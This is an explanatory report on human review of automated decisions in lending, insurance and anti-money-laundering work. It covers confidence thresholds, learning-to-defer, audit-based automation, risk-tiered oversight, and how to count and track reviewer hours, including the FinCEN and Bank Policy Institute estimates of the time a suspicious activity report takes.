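A model's confidence depends on the data it has. If an applicant's income fell during parental leave but the file doesn't mention the leave, a credit model may predict financial trouble with 97% confidence. When only cases below a confidence threshold go to review, that application won't reach an underwriter who might have asked why the income fell. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, points out that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence.

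A model's confidence is especially unreliable when conditions change. Yu's team applied their river model to ten other sites without retraining it, and its error rate rose to between 34% and 83%. The confidence threshold still sent only 8% to 36% of days to review. A lender could have the same problem when it enters a new country or a recession begins. A separate check, which compared each day's data with the training data, flagged every day at all ten sites, which was safe but meant reviewing everything.

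*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tests conformal prediction on 15 datasets, including card fraud and credit default. This method gives each case a set of plausible answers and guarantees that the set contains the true one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. When there are two possible answers, a case goes to a person if its set contains both or neither.

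The 90% guarantee applies to all cases together, so good results on ordinary cases can hide failure on rare ones. Among Taiwanese credit card customers who defaulted, the set contained the true answer only 57.7% of the time. Using separate thresholds for defaulters and non-defaulters raised this to 90.3%. For one kind of truck fault, the set contained the true answer less than 1% of the time.

The study's cost savings warrant more caution because the main comparison treats reviewers as almost free. Its cheapest method sent 71.9% of cases to people at a reported average cost of 0.021 per case, on a scale where a false alarm costs 1. Each review could therefore have cost at most 0.03. In a separate test that charged 0.5 per review, the method still cost 38.6% less than a tuned threshold with no reviewers. The researchers found that the savings last only while reviewers are wrong less than 18%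 of the time.

### Limited reviewer time

If there isn't time for every worthwhile review, the firm should compare reviews by their net value per hour. Suppose an adjuster costs $60 an hour. The claim in the first example takes 20 minutes to review, and the review has a net value of $30.40. A more complicated claim has a 10% chance of error and $5,000 at stake, but the adjuster catches only 20% of such errors and needs a full hour. Reviewing it has a net value of $31, about the same as reviewing the first claim. In that hour, the adjuster could review three of the simpler claims for a total net value of $91.20, so the simpler claims should come first even though the complicated one is riskier.

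Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a similar ranking in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, using 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half the answers were wrong, and reviewers could check 144. The paper compared a queue ranked by risk alone with one ranked by risk multiplied by severity and by how easily a reviewer could fix the error. Both queues found almost the same number of wrong answers, but about 102 of those in the second queue were fixable, compared with 43 in the first. The second queue reduced the share of wrong answers left uncorrected from 88.1% to 71.6%.

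The second queue left out every answer that overstated how widely a finding applied, because such errors are hard to fix, and the total severity of the unreviewed errors rose. An insurer that ranked claims this way might correct many misread invoices and never reach a mistaken medical judgement. The insurer could avoid this by reserving some review hours for severe errors. Park's team also constructed the errors and used fixed rules in place of human reviewers, so a claims department may not get the same gain.

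The detection rate can also depend on how many cases a person reviews. Reviewers who have already read 80 files may catch fewer errors in the next 20, so adding cases to the queue can make reviewing those already in it less useful. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a system that accounts for each person's accumulated workload and sets upper and lower limits on it.

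Under Lonkar's approach, a model does not qualify to act alone if no confidence threshold satisfies both the limit on errors and the limit on review hours. This would prevent a firm short of reviewers from simply lowering the threshold until its staff can handle the queue.

### Passing cases to particular reviewers

A threshold determines whether a case goes to a person, but not which person. Learning-to-defer methods estimate whether the model or a particular reviewer is most likely to get each case right.

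Alves, Leitão and colleagues built such a system for fraud alerts (*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, 2024). One model estimates the chance of fraud. A second uses past decisions to estimate how likely each analyst is to be right about a given kind of case. A scheduling program then assigns the whole batch at once, within each analyst's daily limit. The system needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which makes it more practical than earlier methods that needed every analyst's opinion on every case.

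The researchers, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested the system on synthetic bank account applications, about 1.1% of them fraudulent. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The nine analysts were also simulated, so the result doesn't show how well the system would predict real analysts' mistakes.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) argues that an analyst who is better than all their colleagues at everything should take only the hardest cases, where the others are most likely to fail. The paper also notes that training data is incomplete because a bank never finds out whether a purchase it declined was fraudulent. Similarly, lenders don't find out whether applicants they refused would have repaid. Methods trained on such data therefore have the least evidence about adverse decisions, where it is most needed.

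More complicated methods don't always do better than a confidence threshold. In Yu's river study, a learned estimate of risk was slightly better at identifying likely errors, but it sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% under the threshold, and cost more overall. The threshold is a sensible starting point, and a firm should replace it only if the alternative does better on the firm's own recent cases.

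Any of these methods may also give some groups of customers much less human review than others. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) shows mathematically that consulting a person improves a decision only if what that person knows could change it, and recommends checking which groups lose human review when a firm applies this principle.

### When audit evidence permits automation

The net-value formula treats each case separately, so it undervalues random checks. Reviewing a payment to which the model assigns a very high confidence score usually loses money. But hundreds of such reviews show whether those scores are accurate, and the bank can use the results to justify leaving thousands of other payments to the software.

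*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure. A fraud model scores each payment, and the bank considers letting software approve the payments with the lowest scores and block those with the highest. The bank first sets limits, for example that no more than 2% of automatically approved payments may be fraudulent. It then audits a random share of payments and waits for the true outcomes, which may arrive weeks later through customer disputes. It calculates a statistical upper bound on the error rate from the outcomes known so far and adds an allowance for the age of the evidence. If the total is within the bank's limit, the software may act; otherwise, analysts decide.

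On one day in the test data, the bank had outcomes for 6,643 audited payments with low scores, of which 85 (1.28%) were fraudulent. The upper limit on that rate was 1.906%, so the software could approve such payments. It approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments and left the other 490 to analysts. Analysts also audited 308 of the approved payments, so they reviewed 798 in all, or 24.4% of the day's total. The evidence did not justify blocking any payments automatically. Of the approved payments, 41 (1.48%) later proved fraudulent, which was within the limit.

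Deng ran the procedure on three sets of real transactions.

| Dataset | Contents | Fraud limit for automatic approval | Audit rate | Automated | Total reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | Online payments | 2% | 10% | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| ULB-Worldline | Two days of European card payments | 0.1% | 20% | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Elliptic++ | Bitcoin transactions | 2% | 30% | 81.3% | 43.1% |

The last two columns add up to more than 100% because analysts audit some automated transactions. Only the Bitcoin data provided enough evidence to block transactions automatically. On both sets of card and online payments, a person had to make every decision to block a payment, and a mistaken block harms an honest customer.

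Deng compared four audit rates on the online payments, with a three-day wait for outcomes, and found that a 10% rate needed less review than 5% or 30%. The split between audits and other reviews can be calculated from the paper's totals because audits cover a fixed share of the automated payments.

| Audit rate | Payments left to analysts | Audits of automated payments | Total reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
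| 5% | 23.2% | 3.8% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 14.7% | 8.5% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 11.9% | 17.6% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 10.9% | 26.7% | 37.6% |

At a 5% audit rate, evidence accumulates slowly, so the software is allowed to handle fewer payments. Raising the rate to 10% adds 4.7 percentage points of auditing but removes 8.5 points of ordinary review. Beyond 10%, extra audits add much more work than they save, since most of the payments that could qualify for automation already have. The main experiment gave a slightly higher total at 10% (24.1%), which is still below the totals for the other three rates. The best rate differs between datasets. When outcomes arrived immediately, it was 20% for both the card payments and the Bitcoin transactions.

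Delay reduces automation because the bank can't count recent audits until their outcomes arrive, so it has to rely on older evidence. With a 10% audit rate on the card payments, automation was permitted 25.4% of the time with no delay, 12.1% with a three-hour delay and 2.9% with a seven-hour delay. On the Bitcoin data, a delay of seven time steps cut automation from 75.3% to 42.4%.

The allowance for old evidence matters even more. Deng proves that past audits can't guarantee anything about today's payments unless the bank assumes some limit on how fast fraud changes, and the bank has to choose that limit itself. The high automation rates in the first table were calculated assuming no change. If the bank instead assumes that the fraud rate among approved online payments could rise each day by up to 2.5% of its risk limit, automation falls from 84.4% to 5.4%. If the allowance is too small,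 the procedure can approve unsafe automation, which it did up to 99.96% of the time in one simulation where the bank wrongly assumed no change. Too large an allowance is safe but blocks most automation that would have been acceptable.

Deng also could not find one allowance that works everywhere. A fourth dataset contained synthetic account applications. According to a test Deng had specified in advance, the strictest setting should have returned all of them to analysts, but 99.2% stayed automated.

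Simpler policies sometimes needed less work. On the card payments, fixed thresholds chosen from earlier audits required review of 29.1% of payments instead of 46.0%, and fraud still stayed within the limit. The advantage of Deng's procedure is its guarantee, but that guarantee depends on the bank's assumption about change and covers only the number of frauds, not their value. On the card payments, fraud's share of the money approved was about three times its share of the payments approved.

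Deng simulated the audits and the delays, and each simulated audit revealed the true outcome, but real analysts miss some fraud. If the bank had relied on analysts who caught only half the fraud, they would have reported about 43 frauds among the 6,643 payments instead of 85, and the bank would have given the software more authority than its performance justified. A bank that uses this procedure therefore also has to know its analysts' detection rate.

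### Matching oversight to influence and consequence

In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) start by assessing the risk of the system instead of the individual case. They rate how much the model's output influences the decision compared with other evidence, and how serious a wrong decision would be. The second rating combines the severity of the harm, its probability, and the chance of noticing the error in time. Together the two ratings give the level of risk.

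| Level of risk | Ratings for influence and consequence |
|---|---|
| High | Both are high |
| Medium-high | One is high and the other is medium |
| Medium | Both are medium, or one is high and the other is low |
| Low-medium | One is medium and the other is low |
| Low | Both are low |

At high risk, a person makes the decision and controls when the firm uses the model. At medium to medium-high risk, a person signs off on each output before it takes effect. At lower risk, the system runs by itself while people monitor it and step in if something looks wrong.

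The paper's example of a bank loan rates high on both scales, so a loan officer makes the final decision, considers circumstances such as a recent job change, and can pause the model if it shows bias. But elsewhere the paper says that credit approval typically needs only the middle level, so two banks could follow the same framework and end up with different arrangements.

The influence rating is also somewhat circular, because if the loan officer really does decide, the model's influence is no longer high and the risk level falls. A bank could avoid this by first rating the influence the model would have without a reviewer, then using a hidden-output test to see how much the officer reduces it.

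A bank can use the framework at an earlier stage than the net-value formula, because it doesn't need estimates of losses or detection rates to see that its loan model needs more attention than its marketing model. Without those estimates, however, the framework can't show whether the attention helps, and a bank could assign its weakest reviewers to its riskiest model and still comply. A bank could use the risk levels to set a minimum amount of review for each system and the formula to choose further cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a simple way to combine the two, in which a person joins the decision above a certain value or when the customer is vulnerable.

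### A right to be heard by a person

Some people would reject the whole calculation because they believe that someone who loses a home loan or a medical treatment is entitled to have a person listen and answer, even if the decision stays the same. Binns's *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022) discusses a related ideal, individual justice, which means judging each case on its own merits and not by generalising from others. The net-value formula assigns no value to a fair hearing, so it counts a review that confirms a correct refusal only as a cost.

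The objection is right about adverse decisions that a customer wants to contest. A firm shouldn't refuse to hear someone because the expected gain is −$17.60, and it can't refuse where the law grants a right to human intervention. The firm should meet that obligation first and use the formula only for the reviews it is free to choose. Risk analysts already exclude some outcomes from such trade-offs. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes "red line" errors, which no gain elsewhere can offset, and Lonkar proposes error limits for critical facts that a good average score can't override.

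But a right to be heard doesn't justify reviewing every case. An underwriter who refuses a loan after only reading the file hasn't heard the applicant, and a customer whose loan the software approves has no complaint to make. The detection rate also still matters, because a hearing does little for an applicant if the reviewer almost never notices mistakes.

Reviewer time is limited even when rights are at stake. In the earlier lending example, 250 applicants are refused and ten ask for a review. An underwriter with five hours could spend half an hour with each of those ten, or 72 seconds on each of the 250 files. The half-hour conversations come much closer to meeting the objection, provided the lender has made it easy for the other 240 to ask.

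## How to count the work of reviewers

A firm needs to know how long reviews take to decide which ones are worth doing and how many reviewers it needs. Estimates of the time the same task takes can differ tenfold. FinCEN estimates that each suspicious activity report (SAR) takes 1.98 hours of work. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) estimated 21.41 hours from a survey of 15 of its member banks.

Both figures are estimates of reviewer burden, which is the human time spent on review, including second checks, documentation and rework. They differ largely because they cover different parts of the work.

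### What each estimate counts

FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020), a notice on the paperwork that SAR rules create, divides the work into six stages.

| Stage | What staff do | FinCEN | Bank Policy Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring | Run and update the system that watches transactions | Left out | Design teams left out |
| 2. Alert review | Decide whether an alert points to a real risk | Left out | Counted |
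| 3. Building a case | Gather information for whoever will decide | Left out | Counted |
| 4. Case review | Decide whether the bank must report the activity | Counted | Counted |
| 5. Documentation | Record why a case did not lead to a report | Counted | Counted |
| 6. Filing | Write, submit and store the report | Counted | Counted |

Before 2020, FinCEN counted only the filing stage. It left out the first three stages because it lacked data on what monitoring systems cost, how hard alerts are to judge and how much research a case needs. It also could not tell how much of this work served other purposes, such as preventing fraud.

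The Bank Policy Institute asked each bank to add up a year's working hours for everyone, including contractors, who handles alerts, investigations, drafting, filing and quality checks. Each bank then divided the total by the number of SARs it had filed. The 21.41 hours per SAR therefore include time spent on alerts and cases that never led to a report.

A model that closes false alerts saves time mainly at the second stage, so even a very successful one would not change FinCEN's estimate. A language model that drafts the narrative saves time at the sixth stage, which both estimates include.

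### FinCEN's arithmetic

In 2019, firms filed 2,751,694 SARs. Of these, 2,335,559 were original reports and 416,135 were continuing reports, which update the authorities on activity a firm has already reported. FinCEN calculated the hours as follows.

1. **Number of cases.** It assumed that 42% of cases lead to an original report. Dividing 2,335,559 by 0.42 gives about 5.56 million cases.
2. **Case review.** At 20 minutes per case, plus three minutes for each continuing report, this takes 1,874,424 hours.
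3. **Documentation.** About 3.23 million cases did not lead to a report. At 25 minutes each, recording the reasons takes 1,343,872 hours.
4. **Filing.** The remaining 2,243,730 hours are for filing. The time per report varies with its complexity and the type of firm. For a standard report from a firm that doesn't take deposits, FinCEN allowed 40 minutes to write and submit it in a batch, or 60 minutes individually, plus five or 15 minutes for storage.
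5. **Total.** The sum is 5,462,026 hours, or 1.98 hours for each SAR filed. That consists of roughly 41 minutes of case review, 29 of documentation and 49 of filing.

The 42% comes from 13 banks in *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 Bank Policy Institute study. FinCEN applied the rate to every type of firm, including casinos and money transmitters. If the true rate were 21%, the same method would give 9.6 million hours, or 3.5 per SAR.

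FinCEN also had no direct way to tell how complicated a report was, so it used clues such as the length of the narrative and the number of suspects. It discounted long narratives that consisted mostly of digits, because software had probably inserted lists of transactions. It treated about 33,400 original reports, or 1.4%, as complex. The minutes at each stage are FinCEN's estimates, not timings of real cases.

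### Which estimate is closer?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) studied 11 banks' costs in 2018. Its *Bank Secrecy Act* report attributes about 83% of the cost of suspicious activity reporting to monitoring for alerts and investigating them, and about 7% to completing and filing reports. FinCEN's estimate therefore omits much of the most expensive work.

One community bank in the study reviewed about 7,000 alerts, investigated 60 of them and filed nine SARs. Even if each alert took only a minute, the bank would have spent 117 hours on alerts, or 13 hours per SAR. The large and midsize banks in the 2018 study reviewed about 25 alerts per SAR. That ratio is probably too low, because the alerts concerned only money laundering while the SARs also covered fraud.

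Cost data also suggest that the work takes longer than FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours. FinCEN values an hour of this work at $37.79, so 1.98 hours cost about $75. GAO estimated that the 11 banks spent between $309 and $17,773 per SAR, including monitoring and investigation. The two largest banks spent $1,325 and $499, which would pay for about 35 and 13 hours at FinCEN's hourly rate. The Bank Policy Institute's figure of 21.41 hours falls between the two. The hours would be fewer if these banks paid their investigators more than FinCEN's rate, and 11 banks can't represent the whole industry.

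FinCEN's *Supporting Statement* for its 2024 renewal of the estimate explains why the agency kept 1.98 hours. The Bank Policy Institute had surveyed only banks with at least $100 billion in assets and had not broken its total down by task. Of the nine public comments, three supported FinCEN's figure and five disputed it.

FinCEN's objection is strong for money services businesses, such as money transmitters and cheque cashers, which filed about a third of the 2019 reports, but it is weaker for banks. Ten firms, six of them banks, filed nearly half of all SARs that year, so the time large banks take strongly affects any national average. For a large bank's total staff time per SAR, 21.41 hours is the better guide, but applying it to all 4.37 million SARs that firms filed in 2022 would give an implausible 94 million hours.

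Five trade associations, including those for community banks and casinos, also told FinCEN that 1.98 hours was far too low. Their letter, SIFMA's *Reports by Financial Institutions of Suspicious Transactions and FinCEN Form 111* (2024), lists steps such as investigation, second reviews and approvals. FinCEN's estimate includes some of these, but not the investigation that precedes case review. Separate figures for smaller firms would have answered FinCEN's main objection, but the letter has none.

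Some discrepancies have causes other than missing stages. Banks must report most cash transactions above $10,000, which takes little judgement. FinCEN (2024) kept its estimate of eight minutes per report, while the banks in GAO's study reported an average of about 19 minutes. Automated reporting at large banks may explain part of the difference.

A single case can also take far more or less time than the average. A small bank in GAO's study spent about 80 hours on each of two SARs about possible fraud against older customers. Another bank spent less than two hours on most of its SARs, which concerned customers who split up cash deposits to avoid a report.

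### The newest official figures

FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2024) raised the official total to 8,647,050 hours by multiplying the old figure of 1.98 hours per report by the number of SARs filed in 2022. The entire increase of 3.2 million hours came from a rise in the number of reports. The total would have been the same if AI had halved or doubled the time per report since 2019.

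Updating the total with newer filing counts is also risky. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 4.105 million filings, up 8% in a year. This is supposedly a record, but FinCEN's count for 2022 was 4.37 million, so the two counts probably use different definitions. Multiplying the 2025 count by 1.98 hours per filing gives 8.1 million hours, but the apparent fall may only reflect that difference.

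FinCEN (2025) told banks that they need not conduct separate reviews to see whether reported activity has continued, and that they need not document decisions not to file. The 2020 estimate included time for both. Without the documentation, it would fall from 1.98 hours to about 1.5, but banks save that time only if they stop writing these records.

No official estimate had replaced the 1.98 hours by spring 2026. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) proposed a voluntary survey of compliance costs at firms other than banks. Orrick's *Treasury requests comment on proposed voluntary survey of BSA/AML compliance costs* (2026) reports that the Treasury then decided to start with a pilot limited to money services businesses.

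Money Laundering News' *Deregulation on the Horizon for Non-Bank Financial Institutions* (2025) reproduces the survey's question about SARs. The question covers monitoring, alert review and investigations, whether or not they lead to a report, so it includes the stages that FinCEN left out in 2020. But the answer is a single percentage of total compliance costs, which won't show how long each stage takes.

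### A formula for reviewer hours

A lender, insurer or bank can estimate its own reviewer burden with one formula:

hours = (cases × referral rate × minutes per review ÷ 60) + second checks + sample checks + documentation + appeals + rework

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a month and sends 15% to underwriters. The other figures are also invented.

| Work | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
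| First reviews | 1,500 applications × 15 minutes | 375 |
| Second checks by a senior underwriter | 150 files × 10 minutes | 25 |
| Sample checks | 200 decisions × 15 minutes | 50 |
| Documentation | 1,500 notes × 4 minutes | 100 |
| Appeals (reviews on request) | 100 customers × 30 minutes | 50 |
| Rework | 75 files × 20 minutes | 25 |
| **Total** | | **625** |

A lender that counted only first reviews would miss 40% of the work. A lender could also count some work twice if underwriters write their notes while reading the file, because the 15 minutes may already include documentation.

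When cases pass through several stages, the formula requires a separate calculation for each stage, as in FinCEN's treatment of case review and filing. It should also include the time of every person involved. If a committee of four discusses a case for 15 minutes, the bank has used an hour of staff time.

### Seven useful measures

The total alone can't show where the time goes. These measures help, but each can mislead if a firm uses it by itself.

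| Measure | How to calculate it | What it shows | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral rate | Cases sent to a person ÷ all cases | How many cases the system leaves to people | Moving a cut-off changes it even if the model stays the same |
| Active minutes | Time spent working on a case, without waiting time | The effort each review takes | A low figure can mean easy cases, good tools or unread files |
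| Hours per 1,000 decisions | All review hours ÷ all decisions, including automated ones, × 1,000 | The total burden, adjusted for volume | It looks too low if the firm omits rework or contractors |
| Cases per reviewer | Finished cases ÷ full-time reviewers, over a set period | How much work each person completes | Reviewers can raise it by rushing or choosing easy cases |
| Queue age | Time since each unfinished case arrived | Whether customers or investigations are waiting | A low average can hide a few very old cases |
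| Override rate | Changed outputs ÷ reviewed outputs | How often review changes the result | It can be low because the model is good or because reviewers are careless |
| Reopened cases | Closed cases that need more work ÷ all closed cases | How much work comes back | Cases with undiscovered errors stay closed |

The lender in the example uses 62.5 hours per 1,000 decisions. Hours per 1,000 decisions is usually the best single measure of workload, because it combines the number of reviews with the time they take. It does not measure quality, so the firm should report it with the detection rate from inserted-error tests.

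**Underwriting.** One application can need more than one review. Suppose that out of 1,000 applications, 50 go to a fraud analyst and 130 to an underwriter, including 30 that go to both. Then 150 applications reach a person, a referral rate of 15%, but the lender needs 180 reviews. If each review takes 15 minutes, counting applications instead of reviews would understate the work by seven and a half hours.

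Lenders should also record active minutes separately for different kinds of application. In GAO's figures for opening bank accounts, a related task, staff took about 30 minutes to collect and review a consumer's information but more than an hour for a business, partly because they often had to identify its owners. A single average for personal and business loans would be wrong for both. Lenders should also record waiting time separately from active time, because an application may stay open for three days while the customer looks for a payslip, though the underwriter spends only 15 minutes on it.

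**Claims.** Much of the work on a claim can come after the first decision. Suppose a motor insurer sends 400 of every 1,000 claims to an adjuster, who takes ten minutes to check the image model's repair estimate. Garages later dispute 100 of the estimates, and each dispute takes 40 minutes. The first checks and the disputes each take about 67 hours, so an insurer that records only the time spent up to the first decision misses half the work. If the model sets estimates too low, the first checks might look faster while the total work grows.

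The insurer's count also excludes work the insurer passes to others. When software sends a patient's doctor a request for more records, the request may save the insurer's reviewers 10 minutes but take the doctor's staff 30. The insurer should at least count these requests, even if it can't measure the time they take.

**Alerts.** Hours per SAR is a poor measure of efficiency because it depends on how many reports a bank chooses to file. Suppose a bank spends 21,410 hours and files 1,000 SARs, or 21.41 hours each. If cautious staff also file 500 unnecessary reports, each adding an hour of work, the average falls to 14.6 hours. The bank has done more work for no benefit but appears more efficient. When FinCEN announced its 2026 proposal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised a system that made firms "measure success by the volume of paperwork". Hours per 1,000 alerts would avoid this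 problem, provided the bank also counts alerts that its software closed.

Queue age is especially important for alerts because SARs have a filing deadline. Suppose 90 alerts have waited two days and ten have waited 40. The average wait is less than six days, but a SAR for one of the ten oldest alerts may already be late. The bank should track the age of its oldest alerts as well as the average.

### Recording the time

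**System logs** record when a reviewer opens a file and submits a decision. They are cheap and cover every case, but they measure how long a file is open, not how long anyone works on it. An underwriter who opens a file at 11:50, has lunch and decides at 13:05 appears to have spent 75 minutes on it. Firms can pause the clock after five minutes without typing or clicking, but that also excludes time spent reading a long medical report or talking to a customer. If a doctor signs 50 denials in one batch, the log can't show how much attention each received.

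In a **time study**, an observer times a sample of reviews and notes what the reviewer does at each step. In a less intrusive version, reviewers receive messages at random moments asking what they are working on. If they answer "documentation" to 120 of 400 messages, documentation takes about 30% of their time, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 35%. Time studies can capture phone calls and work on paper, but they are expensive. People may also work more carefully, or faster, when they know someone is timing them.

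Surveys ask reviewers or managers to estimate from memory how long reviews take. Surveys are the easiest way to compare firms, but people may remember difficult cases better than routine ones, and firms may define the same task differently. Some firms can't break the time down by task. Only eight of the 11 banks GAO studied reported separate times for monitoring, investigating and reporting.

Staffing totals, which the Bank Policy Institute's banks used, start from the hours a whole team works. Few methods are more complete, because these totals can include meetings, training and work outside the main system. However, they do not show how that time was divided among tasks, so if an underwriter also advises branches on new loans, reviews will look slower than they are.

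A firm gets the most reliable result by comparing methods. Suppose ten analysts work 1,400 hours in a month, and the system logs show 850 hours of active review. A short time study shows that they spent another 250 hours on documents and calls outside the system, and 200 on meetings and training. That leaves 100 hours, or 7%, unexplained. The firm would have missed the 250 hours of review outside the system if it had used only the logs, and would have counted meetings and training as review if it had used only staffing totals.

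### Who benefits from a high or low figure

The Bank Policy Institute wants regulators to require less work from its members, so a high figure helps its case. When it released the 21.41-hour figure, its president, Greg Baer, said that examiners "push banks to investigate irrelevant matters". Still, the costs GAO reported suggest that the survey is roughly right for large banks. The institute did not publish a breakdown, though, so nobody can check whether alerts, investigations or quality checks account for most of the hours.

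A low estimate makes an agency's own rules look cheaper, and FinCEN has kept the same low estimate since 2020. But it now wants to reduce the burden, and says the new survey may support "deregulatory proposals". It promises not to use the answers for supervision or enforcement, so firms have less reason to hide how they work. They know, though, that reporting high costs could bring lighter rules, and those with the most complaints may be the most likely to respond.

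Similar pressures exist inside a firm. The manager who bought an AI tool would like review times to fall, while the head of a review team may need long ones to justify more staff. Reviewers who are judged on speed have a reason to close files quickly and finish the notes later, outside the timed system. Someone who doesn't run the tool or the team, such as an internal auditor, should choose the definitions and collect the data. That person should also publish the hours and the number of cases separately, so that others can recalculate the average if they disagree about what to count.

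## How to tell whether the work is rising or falling

A firm can count its reviewers' hours accurately and still misjudge whether AI is saving work. A model changes which cases reach people, so the average review can get longer while the total work shrinks. If the number of cases then grows, the saving can disappear.

### One bank before and after a model

Suppose a bank's monitoring system produces 10,000 alerts a quarter. Of these, 8,000 are easy and take an analyst ten minutes each. An easy alert might be for a large deposit that turns out to come from the sale of a house. The other 2,000 are hard, often because the money has passed through several accounts, and take an hour each.

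The bank then introduces a model that closes 6,000 of the easy alerts without anyone reading them. Analysts check a random 10% of these, spending ten minutes on each. The bank also gives analysts a tool that gathers records for the remaining alerts, which reduces the time per alert to eight minutes for easy ones and 54 for hard ones. Because monitoring is now cheaper, the bank later extends it to more transactions, and the number of alerts rises by 60%.

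| | Before the model | With the model | With 60% more alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 10,000 | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| Hours on easy alerts | 1,333 | 267 | 427 |
| Hours on hard alerts | 2,000 | 1,800 | 2,880 |
| Hours on sample checks | 0 | 100 | 160 |
| **Total hours** | **3,333** | **2,167** | **3,467** |
| Average minutes per alert reviewed, without sample checks | 20 | 31 | 31 |
| Hours per 1,000 alerts | 333 | 217 | 217 |

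In the second column, total hours are down by 35%, but the average review takes 55% longer. Analysts handle both kinds of alert faster than before, and the average rises only because most of the easy alerts have gone. A manager who tracked alerts finished per hour would see the figure fall from three to fewer than two and might conclude that the tool had slowed the analysts down.

The bank saves a net 1,167 hours. Closing alerts automatically saves 1,000, and faster review saves 267, but the sample checks take 100. Most of the saving therefore depends on whether the model is right to close those 6,000 alerts.

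In the third column, analysts work 133 hours more than before the model. Any growth in alerts above about 54% would have cancelled the saving in total hours. The model still reduces the work per alert, because the bank now examines 6,000 more alerts for 4% more work. But a bank that had dismissed a third of its analysts after the first quarter would now be badly short of staff. A bank needs total hours to plan staffing and hours per 1,000 alerts to judge efficiency.

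### Keeping the case mix fixed

Case mix, the proportions of easy and hard cases, can also distort hours per 1,000 alerts. The third column assumes that the extra 6,000 alerts include the same share of hard cases as before. If they were all easy, the total would be 2,442 hours, or 153 per 1,000 alerts. If half of them were hard, the total would be 5,004 hours, or 313 per 1,000. The analysts and the model perform equally well in both scenarios.

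To remove this effect, the bank can choose a reference mix, such as the 80% easy and 20% hard alerts it had before the model, and apply it to every quarter. With the model, an easy alert takes an average of 2.75 minutes of staff time, because people review only a quarter of them and check a few of the rest. A hard alert takes 54 minutes. The calculation is

0.8 × 2.75 + 0.2 × 54 = 13 minutes per alert, or 217 hours per 1,000 alerts.

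The result is 217 whatever the extra alerts look like. If it changes from one quarter to the next, something other than the recorded mix has changed.

The bank should classify alerts by difficulty using facts that neither the model nor the analyst can alter, such as the number of accounts involved. If it classifies an alert as hard because the review took a long time, a faster tool will turn hard alerts into easy ones. Classes based on the model's score also change whenever the bank retrains the model.

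Two classes may also be too few. The model will probably close the simplest of the easy alerts, so those left for reviewers may have taken 12 minutes each before, not ten. In that case the tool saves four minutes on each, and comparing ten with eight understates its effect. A lender could separate salaried from self-employed applicants, and a motor insurer could separate windscreen claims from injury claims.

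### Work that moves to other teams

The alert team's hours do not include all the work the model creates. Suppose the bank's data scientists and validators spend 300 hours a quarter testing and retraining the model, quality checkers spend 150 hours on its summaries, and the complaints team spends 100 more hours with customers whose accounts the bank has restricted. Counting these 550 hours reduces the saving from 1,167 hours to 617, or from 35% to about 19%.

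These should be changes in hours, not totals. If someone used to spend 80 hours a quarter adjusting the old monitoring rules and no longer does, the bank should subtract those 80 hours.

Appeals are easy to miss because they arrive late. An insurer that automates part of its claims work in January may not receive most of the disputes until April, so the review work looks low in the first quarter and high in the second. The insurer should count each appeal in the quarter of the original decision and treat totals for recent quarters as incomplete.

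### Faster review or emptier review

Hard alerts in the example take six minutes less than before. The tool may have saved analysts from collecting records, or analysts may have stopped reading those records. The timing data look the same either way, so the bank can count the six minutes as a saving only if the detection rate has stayed steady.

The bank can measure this by planting known cases in the queue, as in the inserted-error tests described earlier. Before the bank introduces the model, there is no model output to correct, so the nearest equivalent is to insert disguised copies of past laundering cases and count how many of them analysts escalate. Once the model is in use, the bank repeats the test with similar cases and counts a planted case as missed if the model closes it and nobody reopens it.

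Suppose analysts escalate 140 of 200 planted cases before the change and 110 of 200 after it. The escalation rate has fallen from 70% to 55%, a drop of 15 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 24. With only 60 cases in each period, the same drop could easily be due to chance.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the territory's banks, also says in *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) that boards should expect clear evidence that AI is "accelerating investigations without compromising judgement".

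*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) shows how to measure speed and accuracy on the same cases. In this experiment, participants checked whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can grant when the defendant doesn't respond. One group had an AI assistant and the other did not. Each participant reviewed 12 randomly assigned cases, and the website recorded the time spent on each requirement along with the decision and the participant's confidence.

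In the experiment, the website marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied after ten minutes. A working system should avoid this, because an insurer's records would then show reviews as completed when the reviewers had run out of time.

### Introducing the tool to one team at a time

A before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of AI with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime, such as new rules, new staff or a wave of fraud. A bank can avoid much of this problem by introducing the tool to different teams at different times, in random order, and comparing teams that have it with teams still waiting.

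Suppose a bank divides its teams into three groups and assigns alerts to them at random. The table shows hours per 1,000 alerts with the case mix held fixed. In the third quarter, the bank also tells all teams to write shorter records.

| Quarter | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No group has the tool | 340 | 320 | 330 |
| 2. Group 1 starts | 250 | 320 | 330 |
| 3. Group 2 starts; all groups write shorter records | 210 | 190 | 290 |
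| 4. Group 3 starts | 210 | 190 | 200 |

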